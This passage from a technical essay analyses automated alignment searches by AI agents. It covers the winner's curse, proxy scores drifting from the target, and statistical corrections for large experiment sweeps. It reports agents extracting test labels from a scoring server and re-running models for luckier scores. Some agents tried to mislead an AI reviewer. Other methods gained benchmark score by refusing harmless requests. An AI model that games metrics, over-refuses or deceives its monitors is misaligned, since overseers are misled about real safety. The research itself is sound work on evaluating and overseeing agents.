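Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

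The 0.97 is a proxy score. Wen and colleagues say that the test set was essentially a validation set because the agents had unlimited access to the scoring server. Only a cap of around ten submissions suppressed the label extraction and seed picking described earlier. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, according to its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Disqualifying hacks doesn't remove the winner's curse, which also affects honest submissions. Wen and colleagues don't report how many submissions the agents made, so readers can't calculate how large the curse was.

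The researchers then applied two methods from the chat search to two new tasks, checking maths solutions and checking code, and allowed only the hyperparameters to change. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human-tuned baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse.

The fall from 0.97 to 0.47 may overstate the divergence because it mixes two effects. The original score may have been too high, and the method may suit chat better than code. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on code to a poor fit with the task, because the method relies on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much weaker on code.

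Maths and code were also easier to game than chat, so the researchers kept them out of the search. On maths, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of these groups had more correct solutions. Methods that used these shortcuts also scored well on each task's held-out test set of different or harder problems, so those tests did not expose the flaw.

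### The production trial

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a press account that stresses the failure, both describe the production trial as a test of the agents' most effective method. According to the technical report, the trial used a different method, which estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. Nobody has reported a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

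The winner's curse probably explains little of this failure. The method needs the strong model to have clear preferences between answers before any training, and in the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they were found on. This tendency would appear as validity error in any search that used only one model and one dataset.

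### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues changed the rules so that agents could not extract labels. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and they knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw a test item. As in the deception search, five agents worked on each failure, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark. Chen and colleagues call this gap the *headroom*. A method scored zero if it left any benchmark at or below its starting point.

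The researchers kept two other tests out of the search. One was a held-out benchmark for each failure. The other was Petri, the tool used for the behavioural audits mentioned earlier, with conversations of one, three or five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor, which tries to provoke the bad behaviour, and the judge. The researchers audited whichever of the leading methods on the leaderboard had the best held-out score, so the audit scores did not affect the choice.

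| Failure | Methods | Headroom closed by the winner | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | New dataset of text-adventure games |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | New dataset with different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | New dataset in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | New type of attack and new grader |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | New format and occupations |
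| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Unseen regulation from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Unseen games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | New dataset of summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | New subject (science questions) |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | New dataset with repeated pushback from the user |

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. If the winners had been no better than untrained models, the chance of this would have been about one in a thousand. The methods also kept their gains when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in almost every Petri audit. These results are good evidence that the searches improved the target, but weak evidence about how much the proxy gains exceeded the real ones, because a method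 that closed 80% of the headroom on the proxy and 10% in reality would pass the same tests.

### Comparing a maximum with an average

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' winning score is also biased upward.

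Anthropic reports in its summary of the August study that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, while six researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages only the winners, while the researchers' figure averages all the human ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

Averaging several runs doesn't remove the winner's curse, because each run's figure is the highest of its own 150 or so scores. The average is more precise than a single run's figure, but it is still too high.

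### Searches that used a single benchmark

The clearest evidence of divergence comes from searches in which Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve. The first was on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the data that a model reads. The winner closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark used for the search. On the suite's other two benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it did worse than the untrained model.

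In the main study, this method would have scored zero, because the geometric mean is zero for any method that worsens results on even one benchmark. With an ordinary average over the three benchmarks, it would have scored 20%.

The same method closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection. Chen and colleagues report this figure in a chart, but their text discusses only the two failures. If they had tested the winner on InjecAgent alone, they would have concluded that the method generalized almost perfectly. A single held-out benchmark can therefore miss a validity error that two others would expose.

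The jailbreak experiment was larger. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same small model, and each team saw scores from only one benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them.

| Benchmark used for the search | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method | Average change in score on three unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | within 0.03 of zero |
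| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | within 0.03 of zero |

The last column is for each team's overall winner, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sampling noise can explain only a small part of this gap. Each agent scored about 19 methods. If all 19 were equally good and each score had the standard error of 5.4 points estimated earlier for headroom closed on a 200-item benchmark, the best would look about 10 points better than it was. Noise could therefore account for much of the 24.2% on JailbreakBench, but not of the 69.3% or 79.2%. If the target is resistance to jailbreaks in general, the rest is probably validity error. Some of it may also be real resistance to the particular attacks in that benchmark.

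The averages are near zero, but for each winner the score rose on one unseen test and fell on the other two. One of the three tests measures how often the model answers harmless questions. A model that simply refused more often would score lower on that test and higher on tests of harmful requests, so the average is a poor measure of how the winner's resistance to attacks changed.

Chen and colleagues reason that an agent that never sees a test item cannot overfit a benchmark. The single-benchmark runs suggest that this rules out overfitting only to individual items. An agent that knows a benchmark's name and watches its score can still find a method that works only on that kind of prompt. Using several benchmarks makes this harder because one method has to work on all of them, and Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible. Adding benchmarks does not protect against an error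 that all of them share.

### Higher scores from refusing more

Refusing more requests is an error of this shared kind, because a model that refuses almost everything looks safe on most safety tests. The jailbreak experiment rejected methods whose models refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. One rejected method's model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the 58% minimum.

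Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in two much larger searches, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for seven days. They trained against a Petri audit that covered ten kinds of harm at once, with 548 conversations per submission. The score was

score = (share of the ten dimensions that improved) × (geometric mean of the headroom closed on those dimensions)

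A score of 20% could mean that all ten dimensions improved by about a fifth of the maximum possible. A submission had to pass several checks, including one that compared its refusals of harmless requests with those of the untrained model.

| | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions that passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Best score that passed | 21.6% | 38.7% |
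| Best score that failed | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Rejections that involved over-refusal | 69 of 73 | 84 of 90 |

On both models, every submission that outscored the winner failed the refusal check. Without the check, the search would have selected one of these submissions and reported up to twice the safety gain. Some of that extra gain may be real, since a model that refuses more does less harm. But the developers didn't want gains that came from extra refusals, and the audit score alone couldn't distinguish them from the gains they did want.

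The winning methods on the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter models both averaged slightly above their over-refusal limits but still passed the check. The judge rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and the limit for the 32-billion model was 1.024. The winner averaged 1.047, with a 95% interval of 1.024 to 1.071. It passed because the check rejected a submission only if its whole interval lay above the limit. These excesses are tiny on a ten-point scale, but with hundreds of submissions and a noisy check, selection favours methods that break a rule slightly without being rejected, so the winner's curse affects the safeguards as well as the score.

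### Audits across the leaderboard

The two deception audits compared earlier came from a wider test of whether a higher place on the leaderboard meant a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard, each over three turns. Lower scores indicate safer models.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
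|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| About the 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.42 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.65 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from moving up to the median. Above the median, the deception score was no better, and the prompt injection score improved by 0.4 of the total 6.6 points. The deception method near the bottom of the leaderboard had a positive benchmark score but did significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit.

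This comparison is the closest the study comes to varying the number of experiments. The best of n independent draws falls on average at the n/(n + 1) quantile, which is the median for one draw and the 99th percentile for 99, so the last two rows compare about one candidate with a hundred. On this reading, the extra candidates raised the proxy but improved the audit score little. The comparison is inexact because the median method came from agents who had already learned from one another, and the ranking left out methods that scored zero or failed the capability check.

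Chen and colleagues offer three explanations and have not tested which is right:

- The benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which a higher score has no connection to anything the audit measures.
- The small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them.
- The audit score may improve steadily with the logarithm of the benchmark score, which would look like flattening on an ordinary scale.

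The last part of the search produced no real safety if either of the first two explanations is right, and a little if the third is. As calculated earlier, these audits can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 points, which is a reason not to choose between the three. For prompt injection, the audit scale is also a problem. The lowest possible score is 1 and the median method already scores 2.5, so a better method has little room to score lower.

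Chen and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate experiment, which repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches with an extra rule that an AI judge had to find a method surprising before the agents could train it. On sycophancy, the winner under this rule had a benchmark score of 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the ordinary winner, but its audit score was worse than the ordinary winner's and only just better than the untrained model's. On power seeking, both winners scored 41% on the benchmark, but the one found under the extra rule was far safer in the audits. These are single runs, so the differences could be partly chance. If they are real, the benchmark score was a poor guide to which of two winners was safer.

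### Training a Claude checkpoint

The main study trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

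The winning set had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic says this makes it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to cover far more than ten failures. The checkpoint had also already received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data.

The comparison between 65% and 72% is biased in the agent's favour. The agent's figure is the best of more than 50 scores on the audit it was optimizing, while Anthropic presumably didn't choose the released model for its score on that audit. Petri was an independent test in the main study, but here it was the proxy, and Chen and colleagues report no separate test of the winner. They rejected submissions that seemed more aware of being tested or that refused more harmless requests, but they did not check whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that a production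 model goes through afterwards.

### Cheating, and luck that nobody counts as cheating

After the main runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the ones it flagged. The review confirmed cheating attempts in 39 methods (2.4% of the total). In 26 of them, the agent re-ran the same model to try for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one attempt reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result.

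Cheating therefore explains little of the divergence in the August study. The 2.4% is also a poor measure of how much the search benefited from luck. The monitor flags an agent that re-runs a method unchanged, which is cheating under the study's rules, but not an agent that changes one unimportant setting and runs the method again, which is ordinary research. Both agents get another chance at a better score from the same noise.

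Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on scoring well could tamper with the evaluation or overfit the held-out data.

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describe three of their own runs in the post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon, and people who looked through them often came away with wrong impressions. Some agents cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict which runs this would happen in. They also found that a metric often failed to capture the spirit of the task it stood for, even when no agent cheated.

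In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimization pressure will concentrate an agent's mistakes among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues cite the paper to support choosing tasks judged by a benchmark instead of a fallible person. But selection can also concentrate mistakes where a benchmark is weakest, as it did with over-refusal.

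Bowkis and colleagues also expect the mistakes of AI researchers to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the AIs share weights and training data. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, reviewed the cheating, invented the audit scenarios and judged the answers. If they share a blind spot about what counts as deception, the search could exploit it and the audit would not reveal it.

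### Why the runs give no growth rate

Neither study measured the target directly, since held-out benchmarks and audits are also proxies, and neither varied the number of experiments. The ten August searches tried between 44 and 221 methods, but the agents stopped when progress levelled off or time ran out, so the number depended partly on how the search was going. The smallest search had the highest score and the largest had the lowest, presumably because sycophancy was a harder problem than reward hacking. Comparing the ten searches is therefore not useful for estimating the effect of n.

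On average, the best proxy score in a run reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero would give nearly the same figure, because the expected maximum of 40 draws is 81% of the expected maximum of 160. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence that the agents were learning as they went. In one test on sycophancy, agents that couldn't see each other's results closed 17.1% of the headroom after 150 methods, compared with 23.3% for agents that could. Each figure comes from a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a run, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure.

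The researchers also ran 60 more searches to test whether human ideas helped, and plotted the best benchmark score against the number of methods tried. They did not plot the leading method's held-out score this way, which would have shown whether the gap between the two scores grew. The agents saved the code for every method, and Anthropic has released the benchmarks and the research system. Another team could therefore run many new searches and score the leading method on the held-out benchmark at several stages of each.

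## Statistical corrections for large experiment sweeps

Suppose agents try 150 training methods and compare each with the untrained model on a benchmark. Fifteen of the methods really raise the average score and the other 135 do nothing. The team counts a method as a success if its p-value, the chance that a method that does nothing would show at least as large an improvement, is below 5%. If the test has 50% power, the team finds 7.5 of the 15 working methods on average. But 5% of the 135 useless methods, or 6.75 on average, also pass, so nearly half of the successes are false.

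### Limiting false discoveries

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false discovery. In the example, it is 99.9% if the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a method needs a p-value below 0.05/150, or 0.00033. This keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of producing one. It also cuts the power from 50% to about 4%, so more than half of such searches would find none of the 15 working methods.

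Holm's procedure has the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m (where m is the number of tests), the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average share of discoveries that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no discoveries. Controlling it is less strict, since a few errors are acceptable if there are many real discoveries. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which for an FDR of 5% has four steps:

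1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Count that method, and every method with a smaller p-value, as a discovery.

Here are all three procedures on ten invented p-values. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 throughout.

| Rank k | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
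| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six methods count as discoveries without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm, and four with Benjamini-Hochberg (BH). BH accepts the method with the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, here the fourth, and every method with a smaller p-value. The third method therefore counts even though its p-value is above its own threshold.

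Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, describe the procedure as keeping the estimated share of false discoveries below 5%. If every p-value up to 0.019 counts as a discovery, ten useless methods would produce 0.19 false discoveries on average. Dividing by the four discoveries gives an estimate of 4.8%. Raising the cutoff to 0.032 gives five discoveries and an estimate of 0.32/5, or 6.4%, which is above the limit.

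The table gives the average numbers of real and false successes that each procedure finds in the search with 150 methods. The last column assumes a test with four times as many items, which halves the noise.

| Rule | Original test: real, false | Four times the items: real, false |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.5, 6.8 | 14.3, 6.8 |
| Bonferroni | 0.6, 0.05 | 6.8, 0.05 |
| BH at 5% | 0.9, 0.1 | 11, 0.5 |

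On the original test, both corrections remove nearly all the false successes, but also nearly all the real ones. A correction makes a search useful only if the test is precise enough to tell working methods from useless ones. When it is, BH finds considerably more working methods than Bonferroni.

### When methods arrive one at a time

BH needs all the p-values at once, but agents produce results over days and act on them immediately. If the team re-ran BH after every new result, an earlier method could stop counting as a discovery after other agents had already built on it. *Online* procedures make a final decision on each result when it arrives, without knowing how many more tests will follow.

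The simplest online procedure, *alpha-spending*, splits the 5% into a series of ever smaller thresholds. It controls the family-wise error rate, but methods tested later have almost no chance of passing. In simulations of 1,000 tests, Robertson and colleagues found that the power of alpha-spending was always below 20%.

Other procedures earn back part of the budget with each discovery. An example is LORD++, which Robertson and colleagues call the online analogue of BH. Suppose the target FDR is 5%, the starting budget is 2.5% and each test uses half of what remains. The first three thresholds are then 1.25%, 0.63% and 0.31%. If the third method passes, the search earns another 2.5% and spends it on the same schedule, which raises the fourth threshold to 1.4%. Every later discovery earns 5%, so if the fourth method also passes, the fifth threshold is 3.2%. (The schedules that researchers recommend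 decline much more slowly than this one.)

Two refinements, SAFFRON and ADDIS, waste less of the budget. SAFFRON, presented in its 2018 paper as an adaptive version of LORD, uses none of the budget on tests with promising p-values. ADDIS also ignores the tests with the largest p-values, which helps when many candidates are worse than the baseline, as most later rewrites were in Hu and Tang's loops. In the simulations, ADDIS had more power than SAFFRON under those conditions unless a very high proportion of the effects were real.

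All of these procedures except alpha-spending depend on steady discoveries. When a search runs out of easy improvements, its error budget shrinks, so a method tested late needs stronger evidence than one tested early.

### What correlated methods do to the guarantees

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any correlation between tests. BH's guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or positively related in certain ways. For arbitrary relationships, the team can divide the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 5.6 for 150 methods, but this loses much of BH's extra power.

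Even when the average false share is low, correlation between tests can make the false share in a single search much higher. Suppose the team compares all 150 methods with one score for the untrained model, and that score is as noisy as each method's. At the uncorrected 5% threshold, about one of the 135 useless methods passes if the baseline score is accurate, and about 50 pass if it is two standard errors too low. The average over many such searches is still 6.75. Robertson and colleagues describe the same problem in medical trials where several treatments share a control group. When correlation is strong or tests are few, they suggest controlling the probability that the false share exceeds a chosen limit, instead of the average false share. A safety team could also measure the untrained model much more precisely than the methods, since it only has to do so once.

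The proofs for LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS originally required independent p-values for full FDR control. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the first two proofs to tests with positive, local dependence. This extension does not cover a search in which every test shares a baseline, because that dependence is not local.

Adaptive reuse of test items is a more serious problem because it makes the p-values themselves wrong, and changing the thresholds doesn't correct them. The online procedures assume that a useless method has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value below 5%, whatever happened earlier. This assumption is false if an agent designed the method after seeing which changes scored well by chance on the same 200 items.

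### Estimating the winner's real score

A strict test can show that a method works, but the measured gains of the methods that pass can be more misleading. In the example, the real improvement of each working method is 1.6 standard errors, but its measured improvement has to reach 3.4 to pass Bonferroni, so any working method that passes has a measured improvement at least twice its real one.

*Shrinkage* is the discount described earlier, which multiplies the winner's lead over the pool by the reliability. With 16 selection items, the winners in Hu and Tang's recorded runs looked 5.0 points better relative to their generation than they really were, and shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6 points on average. But reliability estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shrinkage also treats the winner as an ordinary member of the pool. If the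 winner is a new kind of method, the pool's average may be a poor guide to its quality.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the winner's score without assuming anything about how quality varies across methods. It estimates the winner's true value from its score, given that this method won. In the simplest case, the errors are independent and normal, so the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of that distribution.

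For a winner that scores 93% with a standard error of 2.8 points, the correction depends on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 85% | 93.0% |
| 92% | 88.3% |
| 92.9% | about 39% |

When the runner-up is far behind, luck probably did not decide the winner, and the score needs no correction. In a near tie, the winner's score provides little information beyond the fact that it won, and the estimate becomes useless. Near ties are common in large searches because the top methods have similar scores. The paper also offers hybrid intervals, which avoid the most extreme results because they only have to be valid on average over the methods that might have won.

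A fresh *confirmation set* is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. The team freezes the winner, tests it once on new items and reports only that result. The score is free of the winner's curse as long as nobody uses it to choose again. If the team confirms the top five methods and keeps the best, part of the bias returns. With five equally good methods and a standard error of 2.8 points on each score, the best confirmation score would be 3.3 points too high on average.

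Confirmation also reduces the statistical power lost to correcting for many tests. A team that takes five finalists to a new test set only has to apply Bonferroni to five tests, so the threshold is 1% instead of 0.033%. With the larger test from the earlier table, a working finalist passes 83% of the time, compared with 46% if the correction covers all 150 methods. The working method still has to be chosen as a finalist, and the team needs enough unused test items for the confirmation.

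### Reusing one test set safely

Good safety items are scarce, so teams want to use a held-out set more than once. The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, does this by answering as little as possible. The analyst works on a training set and asks how each idea performs. The system compares the idea's training score with its holdout score:

- If the two are close, the system returns the training score, which the analyst already knew.
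- If they differ by more than a threshold, the system returns the holdout score with a little random noise added.

With a threshold of 4 points, the system reports 72% for a method that scores 72% in training and 70% on the holdout, but roughly 70% for a method that scores 80% in training and 70% on the holdout. The analyst learns something new about the holdout only when an idea has overfitted the training set. The number of holdout items needed therefore grows mainly with the number of overfitted ideas, and only logarithmically with the total number of questions. Once the system has revealed a set number of overfitted ideas, the guarantee no longer holds and the team needs a new holdout.

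Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* updates the public score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 3 points, submissions that score 70, 72, 69 and 75 produce the public scores 70, 70, 70 and 75. Some of the agents in the study by Wen and colleagues extracted labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The margin prevents this on a 200-item test, where one item is worth only half a point. A version without a fixed margin shows a new score only if it beats the record by about one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

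Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's public score stays close to the real performance of the best submission so far. For k submissions and N items, the error is at most a constant times the cube root of ln(kN)/N. Ignoring the constant, that is 37 percentage points for 150 submissions on 200 items and 9 on 20,000 items. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a typical safety benchmark, although the Ladder may do much better in practice than the worst case. The Ladder also does not show real improvements smaller than its margin, and most improvements that a mature search can find are that small.

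### An acceptance test for agent loops

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, designed an acceptance test for loops in which an agent rewrites its own instructions. PACE replaces the rule that keeps any change with a higher score. It compares the new version with the current one on the same items and ignores the items where both are right or both are wrong. The rest works like a bet:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
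2. Bet half of the wealth on each remaining item. Multiply it by 1.5 if the new version is the one that is right, and by 0.5 if the current version is.
3. Accept the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20.
4. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the new version is no better, each bet is fair or unfavorable, and a player in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. The chance of wrongly accepting the change is therefore at most 5%, even though the loop checks after every item and can stop at any time. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee when results are checked repeatedly.

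Wealth reaches 20 after eight straight wins, or after ten wins if there is one loss. The fixed bet also makes small gains hard to accept, because wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the items on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 20% of items, a 63% win rate is a gain of 5.2 points, and a smaller gain would usually be rejected however many items the team used. A smaller bet would lower this limit but take longer to reach 20 when the gain is large.

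ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection items and 120 audit items that the loop never used. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, so the loop had a single large improvement to find.

- Keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these did not improve the audit score. PACE accepted only the real improvement.
- On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with the same accuracy gain, 57 points.
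- On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better 54, but the difference was within the variation between five runs.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers were random. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them false, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under keep-if-better, and the others lost less or nothing. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE in both experiments. PACE's main advantages were that it needed about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better in the first experiment and didn't require choosing the right number of items in advance.

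The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 80 useless candidates could still accept up to four of them on average. ZayxShawn also tried an online FDR rule, which was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. The proof doesn't cover an agent that learns from the selection items before proposing its next change, and ZayxShawn treats that case as a question for experiments.

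### Why stricter acceptance may not improve the result

None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested in their pre-registered study beat keep-if-better over whole runs. The study did not include PACE. On TREC, the question-sorting task, runs using ordinary significance tests with 16 items ended 7.4 points behind keep-if-better for one model and 12.3 points behind for the other.

One of those rules calibrates its acceptance threshold on earlier runs. If new candidates are worse than the current version by m points on average, with a spread of s, and the measurement noise is e, the best rule for a single decision accepts only measured gains above m·e²/s². With m and s both 5 points and noise of 10 points, that threshold is 20 points. The rule improved isolated decisions but not whole runs, possibly because of lock-in.

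Hu and Tang also point out that picking the best of four candidates before testing it, or reusing the items, breaks the 5% guarantee of both the significance test and PACE. In their pre-registered runs, keep-if-better didn't make the models worse, although it had made ZayxShawn's smallest model worse.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because ZayxShawn mostly counted false acceptances while Hu and Tang measured final accuracy. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, keep-if-better made many false acceptances but still matched PACE's final accuracy, because one large improvement outweighed them. Stricter rules probably help most when the agent's answers are random and real improvements are large enough to pass the test. They may do harm when the remaining gains are only a few points each, which is more likely late in a safety search.

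### Reporting a score after the search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, correct the final report without changing the search. Their method, SIREN, takes a frozen shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search never used. It splits the pool in half ten times. In each split, it uses one half to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other half to measure their weighted average performance. It then averages the ten results and estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the items, without re-running the search.

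In a simulation with 500 items and equally good candidates, the best score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN's estimate was within 0.4 points of the true score. When one system tried 50 candidates and an equally good one tried 3, the system that tried 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time.

Weighting candidates is smoother than picking one winner, which makes the error bars more reliable. When two candidates were nearly equal in quality, 95% intervals contained the right value only 89.8% of the time after picking one winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with weights.

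The weights also change what SIREN measures. In the main experiments they are so even that a candidate scoring 90% gets 55% of the weight and one scoring 70% gets 45%. The result is close to the average of the shortlist, but a team that deploys the winner would want an estimate for the winner alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference explains part of the other methods' apparent bias. When they compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. These tests used fresh items and short lists, where the winner's curse is small. SIREN's guarantees are also conditional on the completed search, and the paper leaves open-ended adaptive search to future work.

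### Errors that no correction detects

All of these methods control errors about the proxy, so a training method that reliably raises a misleading score will still pass them. For example, a model that refuses every question and scores 99%, against 80% for the untrained model, easily passes a Bonferroni correction for 150 methods on 200 items. ZayxShawn says that PACE "cannot certify improvements the dev set cannot see". PACE also can't reject an improvement that appears only on the selection items.

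Bastani and colleagues note that corrections for the winner's curse generally assume unbiased estimates. But of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, all but two relied on model-based estimates that can be biased.

Strict corrections can make exploits a larger share of what passes. If the search that opened this section also included an average of 1.5 exploits, and they always passed because their scores were so high, they would make up about 10% of the successes without a correction. With Bonferroni, they would make up about 70%, because most of the real improvements are too small to pass. On the test with four times as many items, their share under Bonferroni would be about 18%, because more of the working methods pass.

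## How much divergence to expect at realistic numbers of experiments

How much a developer loses by skipping these corrections depends partly on how many methods its agents try. Chen and colleagues give the most complete counts.

| Search | Agents and time | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, small model | 5 agents, up to 48 hours | 44 to 221, usually 150 or more |
| Ten failures at once, 32-billion-parameter model | 12 agents, 7 days | 340 |
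| Ten failures at once, 72-billion-parameter model | 12 agents, 7 days | 227 |
| Ten failures at once, early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint | about 60 hours | over 50 |

The ten single-failure searches produced 1,601 methods in total, but each failure had its own leaderboard. The luck in any one winner's score therefore comes from selecting the best of about 150 methods.

Much larger searches are already affordable on small models. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, so each of 150 methods takes at most 1.6 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at $4 an hour, which makes each method cost about $6, plus half an hour of training on one graphics processor. Ten thousand methods would cost about $64,000 and use 5,000 processor-hours, and a million would cost $6.4 million and use 500,000 processor-hours. Searches are slower on larger models. Each submission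 took about six agent-hours on the 32-billion-parameter model and nine on the 72-billion-parameter one, with eight processors per agent.

AI companies now run enough agents to make such numbers plausible. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, and the 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000. A Russian news account of the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agent time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. More than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once.

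If agents spent all of that time the way Chen and colleagues' agents did, each researcher's agents would test about 28 methods a day, and a team of 50 would reach 10,000 in seven days. Agents presumably spend most of that time on other work, such as writing code and watching training runs, so 28 a day is an upper estimate.

### Why 150 methods count as fewer

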